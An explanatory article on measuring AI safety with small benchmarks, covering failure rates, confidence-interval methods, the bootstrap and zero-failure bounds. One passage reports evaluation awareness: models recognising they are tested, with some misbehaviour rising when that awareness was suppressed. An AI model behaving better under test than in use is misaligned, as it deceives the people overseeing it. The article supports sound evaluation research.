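# How much a few hundred curated test items can tell us about an AI model's safety

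## What a small safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or scenarios that researchers use to measure how often an AI model responds unsafely. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The prompts range from blunt requests for bomb-making instructions to ambiguous conversations about self-harm. The result is usually a single percentage called the *failure rate*, the share of prompts to which the model responded unsafely.

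Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Yet several of the best-known benchmarks contain only 100 to about 500 prompts.

### From prompt to percentage

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is one of the smallest benchmarks, designed to catch only the most glaring safety problems. One researcher drafted the *items*, which are individual test prompts or scenarios. The other researchers revised them over several rounds, and at least three people independently checked each one. The final set has 100 short English prompts, 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse.

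The team then gave all 100 items to 15 models. Each model answered every item twice, once with no further instructions and once with a system prompt telling it to take care, which produced 3,000 responses. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Three trained *raters* labelled every response safe or unsafe, following written guidelines rather than their own opinions. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, and the majority decided the rest. A model's failure rate is the percentage of its responses labelled unsafe. Without the system prompt, the open model Dolly v2 failed on 69% of the items, GPT-4 on 1% and Claude 2.1 on none.

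In symbols, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the label on item *i* is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". For *n* items,

failure rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*.

When the prompts are attacks, meaning attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, researchers call the same average the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way but uses a program, called a *judge*, to assign the ones and zeros. A judge is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes.

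An average failure rate doesn't show how severe the failures are. Telling a user to start a Ponzi scheme and explaining how to build a bomb each count as one failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, while only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. The failure rate also depends on how the model is configured. In the tests by Vidgen and colleagues, the cautious system prompt alone cut unsafe responses from 25% to 16% across the 15 models.

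### Why the sets stay small

XSTest, StrongREJECT, AdvBench and HarmBench are other collections of similar size that come up constantly in this literature. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set written to measure jailbreaks, which are tricks of phrasing that get a model past its safety training. It also describes AdvBench, an older set.

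| Benchmark | Items | What it tests | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Refusal of plainly dangerous questions and commands | Vidgen and colleagues |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts | Willingness to answer safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer process | Röttger and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Whether a jailbreak extracts specific, useful harmful information | Souly and colleagues |
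| HarmBench | 400 text items | Resistance to attacks that seek harmful or copyrighted content | Mazeika and colleagues |
| AdvBench | 520 | Resistance to attacks built on harmful requests that a language model wrote | Souly and colleagues |

"Failure" means different things in different rows. A model fails XSTest's 250 safe prompts by refusing them, so a model that refused everything would fail all 250 but score perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests. Röttger and colleagues add 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts to catch models that comply with everything. StrongREJECT grades responses instead of reporting a simple share. Its judge gives a refusal 0 and scores any other response between 0 and 1 for how specific and convincing it is. The full HarmBench has 510 items, 110 of which involve images.

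The sets are small partly because good items take skilled work. Mazeika and colleagues summarized the usage policies of four AI companies, then designed their items by hand. Souly and colleagues wrote 70% of their prompts from scratch, and kept a prompt only if it was distinct from the others, if leading models refused it, and if a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The last condition makes responses easy to check and means that publishing them reveals little.

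Generating test prompts with a language model is faster than writing them by hand, but the prompts can be repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions.

Human labelling adds to the cost. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 responses, each rated by five people, or a little under two dollars a response. Vidgen and colleagues' 100 items led to 3,000 responses and 9,000 individual judgements, a process they call "labour-intensive and expensive". Automated judges have lowered this cost. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks over all 313 of their prompts, and score the responses, for less than a dollar.

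Larger benchmarks exist. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used one with 5,694 items and another with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. But they also tested 77 models on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, so the small sets are still in use.

### Three things the same number can describe

To see what a failure rate measures, suppose a benchmark has 300 items. Two models, A and B, each answer every item once under the same settings, and each response gets one label. Model A fails on 12 items (4%) and model B fails on 21 (7%).

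Model A gave 12 unsafe responses to this list of 300 items. That count is certain for these exact items and requires no statistical inference. Yu and colleagues want researchers to call such a figure an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because "probability" invites people to generalise.

Usually, though, the reader wants to know how the model handles a kind of request, such as requests for phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), rather than one particular request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible items. We can think of this population as every prompt that the same writers, working to the same brief, might have written. A different 300 would have contained a few more or a few fewer of the prompts that A fails on, so A's count would have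 differed from 12. This variation is called sampling error. The quantity of interest is A's failure rate over the whole imaginary population, and 4% is an estimate of it.

When all 300 members of a parliament vote, the count has no margin of error because it describes only those members. A poll of 300 citizens does have one, even though the percentage is calculated the same way, because it is used to estimate the views of millions of people who weren't asked.

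Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so model A might fail on 12 items today and 14 tomorrow. Miller therefore splits a model's score on an item into the average it would get by answering many times and the chance deviation of its single answer from that average. If a claim concerns only these exact items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, but the randomness in the answers still does. Averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Röttger and colleagues removed it by setting their models to respond deterministically, although Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, since it changes the behaviour under study.

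The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the questions in a test set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It defines these terms in *New Report*, its summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The full report concerns tests that score correct answers rather than safe ones, but the distinction also applies to safety tests.

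The choice between them changes the *confidence interval*, the range that analysts put around an estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the estimate is for these exact items, a repeated study collects new answers to the same 300 prompts. If it is for items of the same kind, the prompts are new too, so results vary more and the interval is wider. NIST notes that this can affect rankings, because two models can differ by more than chance would explain on the benchmark itself but not on the wider universe of questions.

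Miller's assumed population gives sampling error a definite meaning, but SimpleSafetyTests is still a hand-picked list rather than a random sample.

The 4% figure is also nearly always different from the share of unsafe responses that people receive from A in real use, though readers may confuse the two. Vidgen and colleagues concede that ordinary users may seldom send prompts like theirs. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI says it built one of its test sets around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also ran those tests without the additional safeguards its products use, so the tested system differed slightly from the one people use. For its earlier model GPT-5.5, OpenAI made a separate estimate from prompts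 that resemble real traffic, which is the more direct way to learn about everyday behaviour.

How far a model's benchmark results can diverge from its failures in real use depends on how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's rate of non-refusal in a category by that category's share of real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of benchmark items on hate and toxicity and 15.2% of those on sexual content, roughly a threefold gap. But hate and toxicity made up about 0.14% of a collection of real conversations, and sexual content about 5.9%. Multiplying the rates gives about 7 and 900 non-refusals per 100,000 queries, a gap of more than a hundredfold. (Yu and colleagues print 120 for sexual content, but their inputs multiply to 900.) The method assumes that real messages on a subject are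 as provocative as the benchmark's items, which is doubtful, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a forecast.

Ordinary traffic is not always the right target, either. Someone worried about criminals wants to know how A behaves towards them, and they send a tiny part of all messages. An adversarial benchmark may resemble their requests quite well even if it looks nothing like normal use. We can judge whether the items are representative only once we have specified which population the claim is about.

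### From "A failed less often" to "A is safer"

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analyze this kind of inference using an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on the standard one. This is indisputable as a description of those patients. The claim that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general is an inference from the sample to a population. The claim that it is *better* is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and perhaps cost.

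They add that the two numbers must measure the same thing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would not show which drug works better, however many patients took part. The scores for Models A and B meet this requirement because both models were tested on the same items under the same settings.

Developers routinely go from describing a model's test results to judging how safe it is. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it responds more safely to challenging requests from real use and from human testers who tried to make it respond unsafely. That conclusion may well be true, but the scores alone are not enough to support it.

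For A and B, let "safer" mean only that A gives unsafe responses less often than B in the use that the claim is about. This is a modest sense of the word. It ignores how bad each failure is, and it ignores whether A achieves its record by refusing half of all harmless requests. Even so, the argument from 12 failures against 21 needs five premises:

1. There are enough items. The gap of nine failures has to be larger than the luck of the draw would readily produce between two equally safe models. Writing more items of the same sort helps here, and does nothing for the other four premises.
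2. The items are independent, in that the result on one gives no hint of the result on another beyond what the model's overall failure rate already gives. AdvBench's 24 bomb prompts are a likely exception. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the rest, so together they supply much less than 24 items' worth of evidence.
3. The items represent what the claim is about. If B's extra failures all come from a type of request that hardly anyone makes, A's advantage on the benchmark may vanish in use.
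4. The labels are right. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge's verdict from the verdict of an ideal expert who applied the safety criteria without error. The claim is about the expert's verdict, but the data contain only the judge's.
5. The model behaves under test as it does in use.

Kaur takes a different approach but reaches a similar list, with three conditions for inferring deployed behaviour from a test: a large enough sample, inputs that match deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts. Independence and labelling are separate items in the list of five premises, and either can fail even when the others hold.

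Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a capacity that researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its results for Astra. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that it tried to measure the effect by suppressing that model's internal representations of being under evaluation. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while other tests showed little change.

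For that model, the distortion seems to have been real and fairly small. A comparison of two models can still rank them correctly if both improve their behaviour under test to the same degree, even though both measured failure rates are too low. The ranking is misleading if model A does better than model B only because A recognises the test more often.

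## The margin of error around one failure rate

A margin of error indicates the likely size of sampling error, the error due to chance in which 300 items the writers produced. For now, we assume that every item is an independent draw from the imaginary population of items and that every label is correct, so sampling error is the only source of error.

### The textbook interval

Let *p* be model A's true failure rate over the whole population. Each label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average is *p*. It lands 1 − *p* above that average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore

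*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent labels add up, so the number of failures among *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

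Analysts don't know *p*, so they use the observed rate, *p̂*, instead. For A, with 12 failures in 300 items, this gives √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 0.0113, or 1.13 percentage points.

The *central limit theorem* supplies the last step. It states that the average of many independent values follows a bell curve, more and more closely as their number grows, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The textbook 95% interval, which statisticians also call the Wald interval, is therefore

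*p̂* ± 1.96 × standard error.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 6.2% for A and from 4.1% to 9.9% for B. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Estimating A's failure rate to within about 1.1 percentage points would take 1,200 items.

### Where it breaks

If a model fails on no items, *p̂* is 0, the standard error is 0, and the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Claude 2.1 would get this interval on SimpleSafetyTests, where it failed on none of the 100 items. GPT-4 failed on one item in the same test, so its interval would run from −1.0% to 3.0%. With 300 items, the lower end falls below zero whenever a model fails on one, two or three.

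An interval's *coverage*, the share of the time that it captures the true rate, is often below 95%. This is a more serious problem than impossible endpoints. For a simple failure rate, anyone can calculate coverage exactly by picking a true rate, working out the probability of each possible number of failures, and adding up the probabilities of those numbers whose interval contains the true rate.

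*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate, for many combinations of rate and sample size. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of tests at this rate. The interval around one failure ends just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592, so at 592 items the interval from every one of those tests excludes the true rate.

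The same calculation for a benchmark of 300 items gives these figures:

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Coverage of textbook interval | Coverage of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 77.7% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 3 | 79.9% | 96.7% |
| 2% | 6 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| 4% | 12 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 7% | 21 | 95.0% | 94.7% |

At the failure rates of models A and B, the textbook interval is about as good as the Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927. When the true failure rate is 1%, the textbook interval misses it one time in five. Nearly all of these misses happen because the model, by chance, failed on no items or only one, which puts the whole interval below the true rate. The direction of the misses matters as much as their number in a safety test, because they make the model look safer than it is. The formula for the margin of error uses *p̂* in place of *p*, so the luck that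 lowers the estimated rate also shrinks the margin around it.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution by calculating a separate standard error for each possible value of *p*. It includes every value that differs from the observed rate by no more than 1.96 times its standard error.

If model A's true failure rate were 2%, the standard error would be 0.81 points, and the observed 4% would be about 2.5 standard errors away. Wilson's interval therefore excludes 2%, although the textbook interval includes it. If the true rate were 6.5%, the standard error would be 1.42 points, and the observed 4% would be less than 1.8 standard errors away. Wilson's interval therefore includes 6.5%, although the textbook interval excludes it.

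There is no need to try the candidates one at a time. The condition |*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96, becomes a quadratic equation when squared, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For A the centre is 4.6% rather than 4%, and the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. The centre shifts as if we had added about four items to the benchmark and the model had failed on two of them. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues recommend a shortcut based on this, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two failures and two safe responses to the data and then applies the textbook formula. For A it gives 2.2% to 7.0%.

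The Clopper–Pearson interval drops the bell curve altogether and works from the exact probabilities of each count. If the model failed on *x* items, the lower end is the rate at which *x* or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which *x* or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. In the usual computing form,

lower end = *B*(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1), upper end = *B*(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*),

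where *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies. The Beta distributions are a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. When *x* is 0, the lower end is simply 0.

This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate. But coverage is usually higher than that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". The method suits someone who must be able to defend the guarantee, such as a regulator setting a pass mark.

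A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *x* failures in *n* items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), and the 95% *credible interval* runs between its 2.5% and 97.5% points. For A, the distribution is Beta(13, 289) and the interval is 2.3% to 6.9%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that A's true failure rate lies in that range, an interpretation people often wrongly apply to confidence intervals.

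A flat prior treats an 80% failure rate as just as likely as a 2% one, which hardly anyone believes about a modern chatbot. With 300 items this hardly matters, because the prior counts for only two extra items. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds ½ instead of 1 to both the failure count and the pass count.

| Method | Model A (12 of 300) | Model B (21 of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1.8% to 6.2% | 4.1% to 9.9% |
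| Wilson | 2.3% to 6.9% | 4.6% to 10.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 2.2% to 7.0% | 4.6% to 10.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.1% to 6.9% | 4.4% to 10.5% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 2.3% to 6.9% | 4.6% to 10.5% |

The alternative intervals are nearly the same, and each has an upper end about half a percentage point or more above that of the textbook interval. The upper end of A's Wilson interval is three times the lower end, so "4%" is a fairly rough description of A's true failure rate. The intervals for A and B overlap, but this does not show that the models are equally safe. Comparing them requires a test of the difference between their failure rates.

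Wilson's method also has a weak spot. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops to about 83.8% when the true rate is close to 0.1765/*n*, which for 300 items means one failure in about 1,700. Most tests then find no failures, and the interval includes the true rate. But about 16% of tests find at least one failure, which puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. These misses make the model look worse than it is, which is usually less dangerous than making it look better.

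*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models step in to protect someone, uses Wilson intervals for these reasons. It has only 30 responses in each condition, and many of its counts are 0 or 30. For 0 of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%. The study warns that its intervals describe variation among responses to a single scripted scenario and do not support conclusions about other scenarios. A different formula for the margin of error would not remove this limit.

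### Simulated benchmarks

Exact calculations take one true rate at a time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), tested how the methods perform across a range of models. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They built every kind of interval on every dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. Repeating the simulation five times changed the coverage figures by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

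At 100 items, the 95% textbook interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, a resampling method, also fell well short of its stated coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs at every size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. The textbook intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

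Leading models' failure rates on safety benchmarks tend to be near zero, but only about one in twenty of the rates Bowyer and colleagues drew at random for their simulations would fall below 5%. The 92.5% figure averages results from the region where the textbook interval fails with those from a wide middle region where it does fairly well, so it is probably too high for a model that rarely fails.

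Bowyer and colleagues also reran the test with less evenly spread success rates. In one version the true rates clustered around 17%, in another around 83%, and in a third they were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The Bayesian intervals, still calculated as if all rates were equally likely, were somewhat too wide on small samples. This problem faded quickly as items were added, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. A 95% success rate means a 5% failure rate, which is close to those of models A and B, but the extra tests didn't cover lower failure rates or samples of more than 100 items.

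*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is closer to the safety case, because four of the 12 fixed pass rates in its simulations (2%, 5%, 95% and 98%) are within five points of 0% or 100%. With 15 items, average coverage across the 12 rates was 69.1% for the textbook interval and 95.6% for Wilson's. With 100 items, it was 91.3% and 94.6%. The lowest coverage for any combination of rate and sample size was 16.6% for the textbook interval and 90.8% for Wilson's.

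Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's score as the truth. With 100 items, the two intervals performed almost equally well. The textbook interval contained the true score in 94.9% of samples and Wilson's in 96.2%, probably because fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%. If so, the result is reassuring for tests of general knowledge but much less so for a benchmark on which good models fail once or twice.

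### What the bootstrap can and cannot do

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by treating the data as a stand-in for the population. For model A, it works like this:

1. Write the 300 labels on slips of paper, 12 marked "unsafe" and 288 marked "safe".
2. Draw a slip, note the label, put it back, and repeat until there are 300 notes.
3. Calculate the failure rate among the notes. It might be 3.3% or 5%, because some slips come up several times and others never.
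4. Do all this many times (Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000) and sort the resulting rates. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the interval.

The bootstrap is attractive because it needs no formula and appears to make no assumptions. For a list of zeros and ones, however, its result depends only on the number of failures and the number of items, which for A are 12 and 300. The number of unsafe labels in each redraw follows a binomial distribution with 300 draws and a 4% chance of failure, so we can calculate the percentiles directly. They are 6 and 19 failures, which gives A an interval of 2.0% to 6.3%, close to the textbook result. The interval for B is 4.3% to 10.0%. Running a million redraws would give the same intervals.

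The extra computing cannot correct for an unlucky sample. The redraws come from what statisticians call the empirical distribution, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (2022) points out that the average of that distribution is the sample average. If A's true rate is 6% and the 300 items happened to be easy ones, every redraw still comes from a sample with a 4% failure rate. The textbook interval has the same flaw, because it also substitutes *p̂* for *p*. With zero failures, all 300 slips are marked "safe" and every redraw gives 0%, so the interval is 0% to 0%, as it is with the textbook method.

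This matches simulations in which Arawjo measured coverage of 91.4% for the bootstrap at 100 items and 91.3% for the textbook interval. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not solve the problem for yes-or-no labels. One that rescales each redraw by its own standard error reached only 87.5% coverage. Statistics teachers have long known about this weakness. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that the common percentile version "badly under-covers in small samples".

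The bootstrap is more useful when the data have a structure that a simple formula ignores. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, ran repeated trials that shared a prompt and game. It redrew whole groups of trials instead of single ones, so the bootstrap used the information about which results belong together. The resulting intervals for individual models were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's.

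Bootstrapping can also help with a statistic that has no simple standard error, such as the ratio of two failure rates, but small samples remain a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues bootstrapped the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, the intervals still contained the true value too rarely.

### How large is large enough?

Miller, whose paper many evaluators follow, recommends the textbook interval and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper partly to argue against this recommendation, though the disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest.

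Miller and Bowyer and colleagues both see little use in the bootstrap for a plain failure rate. Miller thinks it is redundant because the formula already works, while Bowyer and colleagues object that it fails on the same small samples as the formula. They also agree that the textbook interval is fine for benchmarks with thousands of items. Miller's argument depends on the number of questions being "large", and most of the worked examples have thousands. The smallest has 164 questions, but its hypothetical models score in the eighties, so each gets more than 20 answers wrong and the textbook interval does little harm.

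The dispute is about which method to use by default with a few hundred items. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem usually suffices when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance whether a particular benchmark is large enough, and that the safer methods are about as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples. They deliberately used the vague "a few hundred" in their full title to avoid suggesting a fixed threshold.

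When failure rates are near zero, how often the textbook interval contains the true rate (its coverage) depends mainly on the number of failures we expect the test to find. We expect about three failures from 300 items with a true rate of 1%, or from 592 items with a true rate of 0.5%, and coverage is about 80% in both cases. Brown and colleagues found coverage of only 89.8% at 1,876 items when the true rate was 0.5%, so even thousands of items can be too few if the model hardly ever fails.

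The common rule of thumb that the textbook interval is safe with at least ten expected failures is only roughly right. Even in large samples that satisfy it, the interval's coverage can fall to 90.5% at some failure rates, compared with 93.8% for Wilson's interval. Bowyer and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument for safety benchmarks. Wilson's interval takes one line of code and, although it makes almost no difference for a model with 21 failures, it prevents a serious error for a model with one.

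Miller's approach still has an advantage when responses receive graded scores, like StrongREJECT's, rather than safe or unsafe labels. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas do not apply to graded scores, but the central limit theorem does, with the standard error calculated from the spread of the scores. In Arawjo's simulations of continuous scores at 100 items, an interval calculated this way had 94.0% coverage. A version calculated on a stretched scale, which keeps the endpoints between 0 and 1, had 95.1%.

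## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a new version of model A responds safely to all 300 items. Its true failure rate could still be above 0%, because a model that fails on one item in a thousand will usually pass all 300. But the result does limit how high the rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is *p*, the model responds safely to any one item with probability 1 − *p*, and to *n* independent items in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

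(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When a model passes every item in a test, we can put a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is 0.99% for a test of 300 items and 0.57% for the 520 items in AdvBench. Claude 2.1 had no failures on the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests, so its bound is 3.0%.

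Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this *rule of three* to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

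*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of the 1983 examples. A standard contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The old agent would also have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the new agent's record is little reason to switch.

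The bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits that risk between both ends, so its upper limit after 300 items with no failures is 1.2%. Analysts can use either, provided they state which.

Doubling the number of clean items halves this bound, whereas halving an ordinary margin of error takes four times as many.

### From a bound to failures in use

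A run of 300 items with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would produce about 10,000 unsafe responses in a million uses. That figure assumes that all the uses resemble the test items. If only one in a thousand does, the test puts an upper limit of about 10 failures on those 1,000 uses and provides no information about the other 999,000. Kaur makes the more general point that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all come from common requests that the test leaves out.

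The figure of 10,000 is also a limit, and treating it as a forecast can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Applying the rule of three to the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using an average estimate of that rate, which also drew on medical experts' opinions, gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure had made the disorder look less likely.

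Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a full Bayesian analysis, but the choice of prior matters much more with no failures than with 12. After 300 clean items, the flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.0% and the Jeffreys prior 0.64%. For the contrast agent, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowered the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. Someone who can't defend a prior to sceptical readers is better off with the simple bound.

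### Passing by luck

The same equation also gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes the whole test. Kaur calls this the *false-certification* probability:

| True failure rate | 300 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
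| 0.001% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that fails once in a thousand items has a better than even chance of passing all 520 items of AdvBench. A test would need 2,995 items to bring that chance below 5%. For a model that fails once in a hundred, the test would need only 299, so a typical small benchmark is just about large enough.

A clean result is very strong evidence against higher failure rates. If the new version of model A still had a true failure rate of 4%, its chance of passing all 300 items would be about one in 200,000. A developer who saw that result could be confident that the failure rate on items of this kind had fallen.

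The 59.4% is the chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes. The chance that a model that has passed has that failure rate is a different number, which also depends on what we believed before the test.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur measures the shift with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let the worrying failure rate be *p*₁ and the acceptable one *p*₀. For a clean result,

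likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The new odds in favour of the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the worrying failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. A model would pass all 300 items 4.9% of the time at the worrying rate and 22.2% of the time at the acceptable rate, so the ratio is 0.22. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 18%. If the model passed 520 items without a failure, that chance would fall to 7%.

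If both rates are ten times smaller, at 0.1% and 0.05%, then seeing no failures in 520 items is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

Kaur is partly defending benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. At the 1% rate, 138 items with no failures halve the odds and 458 divide them by ten, and AdvBench is large enough for both. At 0.1%, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602 items.

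How far a clean result must shift the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the clean result has to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by a hundred. That takes 915 items at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

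A single failure can count for more than a clean result. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in *n* items is

(*p*₁ / *p*₀) × [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a 520-item test with a worrying failure rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds that the worrying rate is the true one by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. When the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, as here, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the worrying rate is below about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of items, and weaker evidence if it is above. That threshold is 0.13% for 520 items and 0.23% for 300.

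Kaur stresses that when the riskier model's failure rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 items carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, on a logarithmic scale. This is correct but less striking than it sounds, because a single failure is also evidence of safety when the riskier model would average about five. A single failure counts against the model only if the riskier model's rate is below about 0.27%. Between 0.13% and 0.27%, a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than a single failure is of risk.

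A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, an ability that no number of clean responses can rule out.

### What the calculation assumes

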